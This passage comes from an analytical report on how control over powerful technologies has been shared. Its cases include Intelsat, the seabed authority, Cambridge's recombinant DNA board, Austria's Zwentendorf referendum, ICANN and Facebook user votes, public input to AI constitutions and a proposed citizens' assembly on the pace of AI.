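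Each state had one vote in the Assembly of Parties. The agreement calls the Assembly the "principal organ", which overstates its power. It could decide on amendments and had to confirm the Board's choice of director general, but on general policy it could only offer views and recommendations. The Board designed, bought and ran the satellites.

The United States still had technical leverage when it accepted all this, because the Europeans had no rocket that could launch a large communications satellite and would not have one until 1979. Forethought argues that the United States agreed because its officials cared most about a few early choices, above all the type of satellite. They wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Equator and need simpler ground stations. These suited both poorer countries and the US military. By the time the permanent talks began in 1969,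 the network the Americans wanted was nearly complete, so they gave up fairly little by sharing control of it.

If that is right, the date when a technology's owners start to share control may matter as much as the voting rules. Later members of Intelsat got a reasonable say in running the system, but they had not chosen its basic design.

The more equal arrangement controlled the satellites until 2001, when governments transferred Intelsat's business to a private company. By then, regional systems and fibre-optic cables had taken much of the traffic, and the end of the Cold War had left the United States with less need to win other countries' support with cheap telephone calls. The treaty organisation continues as ITSO and has 149 member states (ITSO, 2024). They still have one vote each, but the organisation no longer runs any satellites.

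### Equal votes at the bottom of the sea

Parts of the deep Pacific floor are covered with potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters should belong to all humanity. Poorer countries liked the idea. They had a large majority at the conference that followed, and they were determined to stop companies from a few rich countries from taking everything before others could get there.

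The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 created an International Seabed Authority to license deep-seabed mining and share the proceeds. Each member would have one vote in the Assembly, the Authority's supreme body. The Authority would also have its own mining company, and private miners could be forced to sell their technology to it. A Council of 36 states would supervise the mining. Four of its seats would go to the largest investors and four to the largest consumers of the minerals, but each Council member would still have one vote.

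Many Council decisions would have needed three quarters of the votes, so it would have taken ten states to block one. Investors and consumers had only eight reserved seats between them, at least two of which had to go to Eastern European countries. Mining regulations would have required consensus, which gave investors and consumers more protection than critics sometimes suggest. But a later conference could have changed the whole system and bound countries that had not agreed to the changes. President Reagan refused to sign the treaty, and most other industrial countries also stayed out of it.

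By late 1993 enough countries had ratified the Convention for it to take effect a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. They were about to be responsible for an organisation that had authority over half the planet's surface but had no miners and very little money. Metal prices were low, and faith in state-run enterprises had collapsed with the Soviet Union. In July 1994 the developing countries accepted an agreement that rewrote the seabed rules before the Authority had begun work.

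The new agreement dropped the compulsory sale of technology and divided the Council into four chambers. The four consumers of the minerals form one, the four investors another, the four main exporters a third, and developing countries the last. If the Council cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, a decision needs the support of two thirds of its members and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Every state still has one vote, but three of the four investors can block a decision that the other 33 members support.

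Rejecting a mining application is harder still. If the Authority's expert commission recommends approval, the Council can refuse only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. With all four investors voting, two can block a refusal. This rule gives nearly the final say on the question to a small committee, which the Council elects and which does most of its work in private.

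The Assembly also lost power. On most important subjects, including money, it can now act only on the Council's recommendation. It can send a proposal back but cannot substitute its own.

The drafters even reserved a consumer's seat for the country that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, which could only mean the United States, but it has never taken the seat. President Clinton sent the Convention to the Senate in 1994, where it needs 67 votes. In 2012 opponents announced that they had 34 senators against it, enough to block it. Developing countries had made their concessions before the United States had given anything binding in return, and could not take them back when it failed to join.

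The Senate's resistance is one of the few instances in these cases where elected representatives clearly decided something. A third of the Senate kept the United States out of an agreement that American diplomats had helped to rewrite. That was hardly a victory for insiders, but it is less clear that the public benefited, since few voters have heard of the Authority.

### Mining without the Authority

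The United States has its own seabed mining law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, under which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license American companies to mine in international waters. For decades the law had little practical effect. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing, and within days the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for permission to mine. The US government holds that a country outside the Convention is free to license such mining, but most members of the Authority disagree.

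NOAA has since certified the company's exploration application, the first such step under Trump. Two conservation groups, including the Center for Biological Diversity, sued on 30 September 2026, arguing that the agency broke the 1980 Act by not letting the public review the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November the company said that it expected a decision by mid-December on both its exploration licence and its commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Other firms have also applied. One of them, Deep Sea Minerals, told investors in June that NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance", according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application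 in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

The Authority has still not finished the regulations it needs before commercial mining can begin. When its members met in July 2026, it had issued 31 exploration contracts, and more than 40 governments supported a moratorium, according to the same campaigners' *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Those governments can probably slow the regulations down, but they have no vote at NOAA.

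The Authority remains relevant. The Convention forbids its members to recognise mining claims made outside the system, and a company needs partners in member countries. The Metals Company has relied on a ship from Allseas, a contractor based in Switzerland, and has tested its processing in Japan. Both countries belong to the Convention. Investors may also wonder what an American permit would be worth under a president with different views. But for now, American judges are best placed to hold NOAA to account, and the suit before them concerns American rules on public disclosure, not who owns the seabed.

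### What the leading state needed from the others

In 1946 all the United States wanted from other countries was that they not build atomic bombs. Only a few could have built them soon, and the Soviet Union mattered far more than the rest, so giving fifty governments equal votes would not have reassured either the Americans or the Soviets. For satellites, the United States needed a little from many countries, including ground stations and radio frequencies, and it gradually came to share control with them. On the seabed, it wanted secure mining rights and thought it could do without the International Seabed Authority's permission.

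The pattern fits the idea that outsiders get a share of control when they can withhold something. Such a pattern is easy to find in hindsight, but the evidence for Intelsat is better because the American position paper described each side's bargaining power before the talks and correctly predicted what the Europeans would ask for. The seabed case fits less well. Developing countries gave up most of their advantage in 1994 to attract the investors they needed, which makes sense, but the country they most wanted to attract still did not join.

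Equal votes in the seabed regime lost much of their force before any minerals had been mined, because rich countries would not pay for a system whose decisions they could not block. Intelsat's members, by contrast, started with very unequal votes and made them less unequal after the satellites were working and earning money. In both cases, states kept equal votes in the assembly and gave the wealthier members extra protection in the smaller body that controlled the equipment or the licences.

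The strongest counterexample is the International Telecommunication Union, on which Intelsat depended for its frequencies. Radio frequencies are enormously valuable, yet each member state has one vote on how to share them. Members usually seek consensus, and a government can refuse to be bound by a particular decision, but the great powers have never replaced equal votes with weighted ones. A likely reason is that almost any country can ruin a frequency for its neighbours by transmitting on it, so they need even a poor state's cooperation. Few countries could similarly disrupt a mining ship in the middle of the Pacific.

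## Cases and trials in which the public was given a vote or a seat

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had jurisdiction over the laboratories at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), got both universities to halt some of their genetic research while a panel of residents considered whether it was safe. Internet users later got votes on who ran the internet's naming system and on Facebook's rules, and since 2023 AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. Most of these later schemes gave the public much less power than Cambridge's voters had through their council.

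### Asilomar and the scientists' own rules

In *recombinant DNA* research, biologists cut genes out of one organism and insert them into another, often a bacterium that copies them as it multiplies. In the early 1970s some biologists worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should wait.

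Nobody at Asilomar represented the public, although journalists attended and lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents. The organisers limited discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and changes to human genes. *Dealing With Experts*, published in the activist magazine *Science for the People*, described the wider public argument that followed as the end of a "blank check" for elite science.

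The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines with the help of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Nearly all its members were scientists at first. In late 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged the committee and gave about a third of the seats to people who could speak for public interests, such as lawyers and ethicists. The committee could only advise the NIH's director, and the guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money.

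Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* reviews several cases in which researchers broke the rules, including a San Francisco team that cloned the rat insulin gene in a carrier the NIH had not yet certified, and an American doctor, Martin Cline, who put recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy. Cline lost federal grants over it, which was a real penalty, but a company that needed no grants had little reason to fear it.

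Britain brought outsiders in earlier, through the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, set up in 1976. The group had four members for the public interest, four from trade unions, two from management and a larger number of scientists. Ministers appointed all of them, so it was a committee with some public-interest seats, not a democratic body. The union members had the most obvious leverage because they represented the technicians, who would be the first infected if anything escaped. The public-interest members had no organisation behind them that could refuse to work.

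### Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work, but some of its biologists thought this was dangerous. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause. On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH published its guidelines for such work, residents crowded into City Hall for a hearing. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts that the hearing opened with schoolchildren singing "This Land Is Your Land".

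After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes it as a "good faith" moratorium covering only experiments in P3 and P4, the two highest of four safety classes. The council was asking the universities to stop, but could have passed a binding rule if they had refused. It later extended the moratorium, which lasted until the council passed an ordinance in February 1977.

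The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The city manager considered appointing a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but decided that this would set the members against each other. According to Cambridge Day, the board had seven residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician. None had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would.

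The board agreed unanimously that P3 research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions. According to the National Library of Medicine, the conditions the city adopted included having laboratory technicians represented on the universities' biohazard committees and requiring specific safety training for people doing the research. The ordinance banned P4 experiments. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both told The Harvard Crimson that they were impressed by the board's work.

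The board was itself a committee, since the city manager picked its members. It had no formal power, and the elected council made the decision. But the council followed the board's advice and then set up a permanent citizens' committee to oversee the research. Erik Dahl (1977) reports in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* that three former board members urged that committee, at a meeting in December 1977, to take a broad view of its job.

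The universities had planned to go ahead without asking the city, but they had to wait seven months and work under rules that their neighbours had helped to write. A sceptic could still say that the scientists got nearly everything they wanted. According to Cambridge Day, supporters of the research had the more polished argument, and the existing data favoured them. Later experience also suggests that the early fears were exaggerated, so a board that had banned the work would probably have been wrong.

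The council could do this partly because Harvard and MIT could hardly move their laboratories out of town. The experts' public disagreement also made it difficult to dismiss the council as ignorant. But the council's authority was not secure. In 1977 several scientific organisations lobbied for a federal law that would override local rules, though Congress never passed one.

### A finished reactor that never opened

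By 1978 Austria had a nuclear power station ready to start at Zwentendorf, about 35 kilometres west of Vienna. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported it, as did much of industry and the trade-union leadership. But opposition had grown, and the conservative People's Party (ÖVP), which had previously backed nuclear power, was reluctant to share the blame for opening the plant. Kreisky put the question to a referendum, expecting to win.

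On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted against opening a nuclear power plant by 50.47 per cent to 49.53 per cent. Turnout was 64 per cent, and the House of Austrian History, a national museum, puts the difference at about 30,000 votes. In December parliament banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity. *The AAI-Page* (1998), published by the anti-nuclear Nuclear Monitor, calls the vote the first binding national referendum on nuclear energy anywhere.

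Zwentendorf is the clearest defeat for insiders among the cases so far. The government, the electricity companies and most of the experts they relied on wanted to use a plant they had already paid for, but voters stopped them in a referendum. The owners gave up in 1985, after spending about 14 billion schillings (roughly a billion euros).

The voters' reasons are harder to establish. During the campaign Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought about reactors. If even one in a hundred no voters only wanted to get rid of him, they decided the result. Voters also did not punish his party for the policy at the next election, in 1979, when it won a larger majority.

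Kreisky and his Socialist successors still looked for ways to start the plant, and the argument went on until the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The ban survived until then largely because the two main parties could not agree to lift it. If both had wanted the electricity, a narrow vote might not have been enough to keep the plant closed.

Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power was advisory. Parliament then promised to close every reactor by 2010, but later governments dropped the deadline, and several reactors are still running. Swedish politicians could depart from the result by putting off closures, which was easier than opening a plant that voters had just rejected, as Austrian politicians would have had to do.

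### The internet elects five directors

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit company that coordinates internet names, such as those ending in .com, so that each address leads to only one place. The US government arranged for it to take over this work in 1998. Under ICANN's original plan, ordinary internet users would choose nine of its nineteen directors. The board, whose first members were unelected, cut this to five for the first election, one for each region of the world.

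Anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could register. About 158,000 people did so in 2000, and 76,000 of them activated their membership with a code sent by post. About 34,000 voted in October, which was 45 per cent of activated members and 22 per cent of everyone who had registered. More than half the votes came from the Asia-Pacific region, where companies and national campaigns had signed people up. Voters in Africa cast 130 votes, and the winner there needed only 67.

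Two of the five winners were sharp critics of ICANN. One of them, Karl Auerbach, a Californian engineer and lawyer, asked to inspect the company's records. ICANN wanted him to accept restrictions on what he could do with them, so he sued, and in 2002 a court ruled for him. California law gives directors the right to inspect records, and this right gave an elected outsider more power than his one vote did.

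In February 2002, ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued that global online elections could not produce a representative result and were open to manipulation, and that ICANN needed closer support from governments. That autumn, the board adopted new bylaws with no publicly elected seats. A nominating committee now fills half of the voting seats. User groups got an advisory committee, and since 2010 they have also chosen one voting director.

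Lynn's criticisms of the election were fair. If 130 people choose a continent's director, an employer with a few hundred staff could easily decide the result. But the board could have tried to improve the election. Its own study committee, led by former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, proposed keeping elected seats but limiting the vote to people who owned domain names. The directors had an interest in abolishing the election, since it had brought in people who sued ICANN. Governments and the companies that run domains could have resisted by refusing to cooperate with ICANN, but 34,000 scattered voters could do little except complain.

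### Facebook's 30 per cent rule

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use in a way that seemed to let it keep people's material forever. After a large protest, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, withdrew the change and promised users a vote on any future change that drew more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company if at least 30 per cent of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory.

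| Vote | Votes cast | Active users, roughly | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 666,000 | 200 million | 60 million | 74% for the new terms |
| June 2012 | 343,000 | 900 million | 270 million | 87% against the changes |
| December 2012 | 669,000 | 1 billion | 300 million | 88% against the changes |

Facebook adopted its own proposals after each user vote. The last set, put to a vote in December 2012, included an end to user voting. A large majority of those who voted wanted to keep the vote, but turnout would have had to be nearly 450 times as high for the result to bind the company.

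The company said that it had grown too large for the system to work, and that counting comments rewarded quantity over quality. Hardly anyone voted, but this was partly a result of the 30 per cent rule, since few people will read a long privacy policy to take part in a vote that almost certainly won't count. A random sample of a few thousand users would have given a much better picture of what users wanted, and would have been much harder for the company to ignore if it had promised to follow the result.

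Facebook later responded to complaints about its power by creating the Oversight Board, a committee that reviews decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The board began taking cases in 2020. Facebook chose the board's first four co-chairs, among them a former prime minister of Denmark, and worked with them to select the other members, who included lawyers and journalists. The company, now called Meta, pays for the board through a trust. Meta must follow the board's rulings on particular posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's recommendations on general policy.

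The Oversight Board has had more effect than the user votes. In 2021 it told Facebook that it could not suspend Donald Trump indefinitely without a rule that allowed it, and the company replaced the ban with a two-year one. The board has real power over single posts, while the voting right that users lost before it was created could in theory have blocked a whole policy. Users have no say in who sits on the board, and only the trust's trustees can remove a member, for breaking the board's code of conduct.

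### Asking the public how AI should behave

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, tried letting members of the public write some of a model's principles. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written "constitution", which they use to judge their own answers. The company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults. Participants proposed rules on a website and voted on each other's. Anthropic then turned the rules with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it.

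About half of the public's ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public version was about as capable as one trained on the company's version, and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic did not have to adopt any of the public's principles, but it later added one, about respect for disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Its staff also had considerable influence over the result because they decided which statements to leave out and how to word the rest.

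In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who studies citizens' assemblies, asks AI companies to build on such trials. She criticises Anthropic for relying on a small internal team, a few outside experts and the model itself for the new constitution it published in January 2026. She also advised a 2023 OpenAI programme that paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out ways of collecting public input. She thinks the programme led to far less than a company with OpenAI's reach could have achieved.

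More recent exercises have been larger or more careful, but none has bound an AI company:

- In August 2025 OpenAI published a study in which about 1,000 people from several countries compared possible answers from its models. OpenAI checked their preferences against its own written rules and changed some of the rules. It chose which changes to make.
- Later in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries, how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. That is an enormous survey, but the people in it had chosen to use the product, and they did not vote on anything.
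- In 2026, 40 randomly chosen residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. They were willing to turn ideas down, but they made recommendations to a county, and no AI company had to change anything.

Meta's trials came closer to real deliberation. Landemore describes a 2022 forum in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups, and two later forums on generative AI with over 1,000 people each. The forums showed that such discussions are possible on a large scale, but they did not test whether a company would follow a result that cost it money.

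*Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, warns that online schemes can attract many participants but give them no influence unless an institution commits to act. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) support a permanent global assembly, which began with climate change, but think that public deliberation on AI has lacked a strategy for gaining power. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI, which spent much of 2026 trying to get citizens' deliberation into the United Nations' talks on AI, might eventually supply such a strategy.

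A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have a council choose three AI constitutions from a pool of drafts. The council would include 100 representative Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. Choosing among finished texts is more realistic for part-time members than writing one, but it would give a lot of influence to the people who supply the drafts, including the AI companies.

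### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of the most capable models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon agreed. Eleven days later, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, proposed that a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, should help set the pace. They had already argued for random selection in AI governance in a 2023 Fortune article with Andrew Sorota, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*.

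Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, start from the fact that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down. Each fears losing its lead to the others, and the American and Chinese governments fear losing theirs to each other. Landemore and Tang think this race is a *stag hunt*. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their places, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only out of fear that someone else will. People often describe such a race instead as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does.

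Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. They give one side's payoff, and the other side faces the same choices.

| | The other side slows down | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the other side slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better when *p* is above two thirds. A government that puts *p* at one half will race, because racing is then worth 2.5 on average and slowing down is worth 2. If inspectors can raise its estimate to nine tenths, it will slow down without being forced, because slowing down is then worth 3.6 and racing 2.9.

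More players make a slowdown harder to achieve. Suppose there are six companies, and any one of them can spoil the slowdown by racing. If their choices are independent, each company has to be about 92 per cent sure that each of the others will slow down before doing so is worth the risk.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need a way to verify what each is doing and a witness that all of them find credible. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the companies hire those evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival has little reason to trust the result, and a rival government has even less. This is a good argument for an independent witness, though it is less obvious that the witness should be a citizens' assembly.

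The argument also depends on everyone preferring a shared slowdown to a lead of their own. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Even a government that is 90 per cent sure its rival will slow down will then race, because racing is worth 4.7 and slowing down only 3.6. More assurance narrows the gap but never closes it, since a government that is certain still gets 5 from racing and only 4 from slowing down. Slowing down becomes the better choice only if racing carries a penalty or the government comes to see racing as more dangerous.

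Which game it is depends on what the leaders believe. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone who believes that will not put much value on winning alone. The American government seems to value it highly, and does not seem to be waiting for assurance that others will cooperate. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, and quotes an official at the Federal Trade Commission as saying "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely."

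### Who would obey it

The assembly would have no power over an AI company's money, chips or licences, so a company that wanted to race could ignore its verdict. The assembly would have the most influence over companies whose leaders already wanted to slow down, and who might follow the verdict because it gave them an excuse that investors and rivals would accept.

If a global citizens' assembly had 1,000 seats allocated by population, the United States would have about 40, China about 170 and India about 180. Politicians in Washington would see how few members were American, and senators have kept the United States out of the seabed treaty for three decades over a much milder loss of control. The Chinese government would have or create a different problem. It would have to let outsiders choose Chinese citizens at random and let those citizens speak freely. Otherwise, nobody else would believe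 that the Chinese members were independent.

In her August article, Landemore explains how a broader scheme could secure obedience. She wants a quick consultation through AI chatbots, then live online discussions between people, and finally local and national assemblies that lead to a global one. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the resulting principles would not be enforceable in court, but governments that broke them would damage their reputations. Those who refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips.

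Reputation has some effect, but Landemore says that many signatories violate the Declaration daily and that its influence grew over decades. An agreement on the pace of AI might have to work within months. More tangible penalties would have to come from the governments and companies that control the research and the chips. If they were willing to impose those penalties, a coalition advised by the assembly would be enforcing the slowdown.

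Tang seems to accept part of this. She draws a comparison with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and argues that companies changed their refrigerants only once shared rules set a deadline. The protocol was a treaty between governments, and it restricted trade with countries that did not join.

The assembly would be most useful if the main players already wanted to slow down but disagreed about how much. Each would suspect the others of suggesting a pace that suited themselves, and all might prefer a neutral proposal to no agreement. The assembly could also make finer distinctions than "stop" or "go". Two days before the essay appeared, Tang said in a Japanese television interview that useful and well-understood tools such as translation should keep speeding up, and that computing power should move to them from systems nobody understands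 (SayIt, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, 2026). Ordinary people are well placed to say which risks are worth taking, but they would still depend on technical inspectors to tell them whether anyone was cheating.

Critics doubt that a lottery can give an assembly much authority. Welp (2026), in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism*, argues that such assemblies are no way to restore trust. A global one would be especially remote, because almost no one would know any of its members. In a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang acknowledges that even an assembly of 10,000 would leave most people uninvited, and wants local meetings and more direct democracy alongside it. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published a broader objection that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation. Parties, unions and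 protest movements are less orderly, but they can punish politicians who ignore them.

### What the polls asked

Most Americans want more rules for AI. Austin cites a 2026 Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down.

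Austin uses these figures to argue that AI governance should be representative, transparent and accountable, and contrasts them with deals like the accord that company leaders signed at the White House in September 2026. The figures show that current policy is out of step with public opinion, but not that people want to make the decisions themselves. Someone who wants independent safety standards may well be picturing a board of experts, which is a committee. These questions don't measure whether that person would also support having 40 randomly chosen neighbours decide which models are safe.

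Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* by noting that demand for regulation has surged, while what kind of regulation and who should make it remain open questions. A better poll on who should regulate would hold the rule constant and vary who makes it. It could ask one group whether Congress should be able to block a dangerous model, and ask other groups the same question about a federal agency, a citizens' assembly or the companies' own safety boards. It would also ask whether people would accept a decision they disagreed with, since a body that people support only when it agrees with them has little authority.

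### What the bodies with power had in common

The bodies differed most in what they could stop and in who could take that power away.

| Body | Who took part | What it could stop | Who could end its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge City Council, 1976–77 | Nine councillors, elected by the city | Research within the city | The state or Congress |
| Austrian voters, 1978 | The whole electorate | The opening of the plant | Parliament, by repealing the ban |
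| ICANN's elected directors, 2000–02 | Five directors, elected by 34,000 users | Nothing alone, with 5 of 19 votes | ICANN's board |
| Facebook's users, 2009–12 | Any active user | A policy change, if 30 per cent voted | Facebook |
| Anthropic's public trial, 2023 | About 1,000 recruited Americans | Nothing | Anthropic |

In Cambridge and Austria, the public's decision was backed by law that the organisation it restrained could not change by itself. Harvard could not dissolve the city council, and the owners of Zwentendorf could not cancel the referendum. ICANN and Facebook could abolish the public's votes, and did so soon after voters became inconvenient. Good procedures did not make up for the lack of legal backing. Anthropic's trial was far more representative than ICANN's election, but it gave the public less power.

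The insiders were also divided. Harvard's biologists testified against each other, and Austria's conservatives broke with a policy they had once supported. These divisions made it easier for the public to win, and in Austria they kept the decision in place. Without them, a referendum might never have happened, so it is hard to say how much the public could achieve against insiders who agree. Two famous cases also cannot show how often public control succeeds.

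Both decisions concerned a building that could not move. Data centres can't move either, and local governments have a say in whether companies can build them. But a town that refuses a data centre does not stop the company from developing its AI model, because the company can train it somewhere else and sell it to the same residents. Stopping the model would take an authority with power over the company, or over every place it could go.

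## Counts across many institutions, and experiments on committees

Case histories are a weak guide to the usual outcome, because people tend to write them when something dramatic has happened. Zwentendorf is famous because voters stopped a finished nuclear power station from opening. Hardly anyone writes about the reactors that a regulator approved and that then ran quietly for decades.

Famous cases can give a misleading picture of who usually ends up in control. Suppose that insiders win 80 of 100 disputes over technologies and the public wins 20. If historians write about half of the public's victories but only a tenth of the insiders', readers will find ten accounts of the public winning and eight of insiders winning. Scandals about secretive committees could bias the record the other way. Adding more famous cases would not help, but counting every institution of a given kind, or a random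 sample of them, might.

*Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier studies mostly covered the United Nations, the European Union and the big economic organisations. Many of those studies concluded that these bodies were letting in outside groups because a new norm of public participation was spreading. Tallberg and colleagues drew a random sample that included obscure bodies such as the International Coffee Organization, and found only limited support for that explanation.

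### Regulatory agencies in 48 countries

*The global diffusion of regulatory agencies* (Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín, 2011) contains the largest count of appointed regulators. It covers 48 countries in Latin America and the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, from 1966 to 2007. The published article includes 15 sectors, among them electricity, telecommunications, medicines and food safety, while the 2009 working paper had 16. Each case is one sector in one country, such as telecommunications in Chile, for a total of 720 cases in the published article.

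*Актуално емпирично изследване върху процеса на регулаторната агенцификация в света* (Atanasov 2013), a Bulgarian review of the study, sets out the coding rules. A body counts as an agency if it is an organisation separate from any ministry and concentrates on regulation. An agency that regulates three sectors counts three times. If a sector has several agencies, only the oldest counts.

Governments created about 4 agencies a year until 1989, 23 a year from 1990 to 2002, and 7 a year after that. By the end of 2007, 73 per cent of the 720 cases had an agency. The share was 94 per cent in finance and 61 per cent in social regulation, which protects things like health and the environment. Many agencies merged or changed their names, but governments hardly ever closed one.

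Appointed regulators are therefore very common, at least in these countries. But the 73 per cent figure does not mean that committees control that share of technologies. Some agencies have a single head, and the coding does not measure how independent an agency is, so a minister may still make the final decision. The count also leaves out defence, so we cannot use it to judge whether the atomic bomb was unusual.

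Jordana and colleagues then asked what made a government more likely to create an agency in a sector that lacked one. The best predictor was how many other countries already had an agency in the same sector. The odds were about 40 times as high at the highest value of that measure as at the lowest, compared with about 10 times for the number of agencies the country already had in other sectors. A government without an electricity regulator, for example, seems to have been influenced more by electricity regulators abroad than by its own regulators in other sectors, such as water.

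Imitation is a natural explanation for the spread of independent regulators. Gilardi (2005) found that European governments influenced each other's decisions, and that what the regulators symbolised mattered more than what they did. *The rise of the regulatory state in Latin America*, which covers 19 countries and 12 sectors, also gives some support to imitation. But a common cause could produce much the same pattern. If many countries privatise their telephone companies in the same decade, they may all need a regulator, even if none copies the others.

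Either way, the 720 cases represent far fewer than 720 separate decisions about who should be in charge. If one country sets up a commission after a fight over who controls a technology, and 20 others adopt the same model without a fight, a count will record 21 commissions even though only one followed a contest.

Jordana and colleagues report one result that bears on contested control. Countries had more agencies if they had more *veto players*, such as courts, second chambers and regional governments that can block a change of policy, although the researchers had expected fewer. That would make sense if rivals who can obstruct each other turn to an agency as a compromise, as Moe's theory suggests. But the effect was concentrated in the 1990s boom, and Atanasov notes that Gilardi's later work on Western Europe found the opposite. The measure also describes a country's constitution, so a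 country with many veto players may have had no dispute about, say, its postal service.

### How states have voted since the nineteenth century

Early international organisations usually required unanimity, because governments held that nobody could bind a sovereign state without its consent. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes how this changed. It is a rough review that took about 20 hours and relied partly on conversations with language models, so its broad outline is more trustworthy than its details.

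Technical unions began to use majority votes in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Their powers were narrow, and the experts who attended were more willing than diplomats to accept being outvoted. After the First World War, organisations that managed trade in a single commodity started to weight votes, because exports and imports were an obvious basis for the weights. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank adopted weighted voting at the end of the Second World War. Most of the United Nations used equal votes and majority rule, with the Security Council's vetoes as the major exception. In the 1960s and 1970s, developing countries campaigned against weighting, and fewer new organisations have chosen it since.

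Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, put numbers on the postwar part of this history. They looked for the original voting rule of every intergovernmental organisation that states founded between 1944 and 2005, and got clear information on 266, or 80 per cent. Nine of those had not specified a rule. Forethought gives these approximate shares for the rest:

| Rule | Members' votes | Who can block a decision | Share |
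|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Equal | Only a group of members | 45% |
| Unanimity | Equal | Any member | 35% |
| Weighted | Unequal | Members with many votes, sometimes alone | 20% |

About four fifths of the organisations began with equal votes. This is only weak evidence against the idea that powerful states insist on more votes, because half of the organisations had fewer than ten founding members and many had no great power among them. A fisheries body with five similar members, for example, has little reason to weight their votes.

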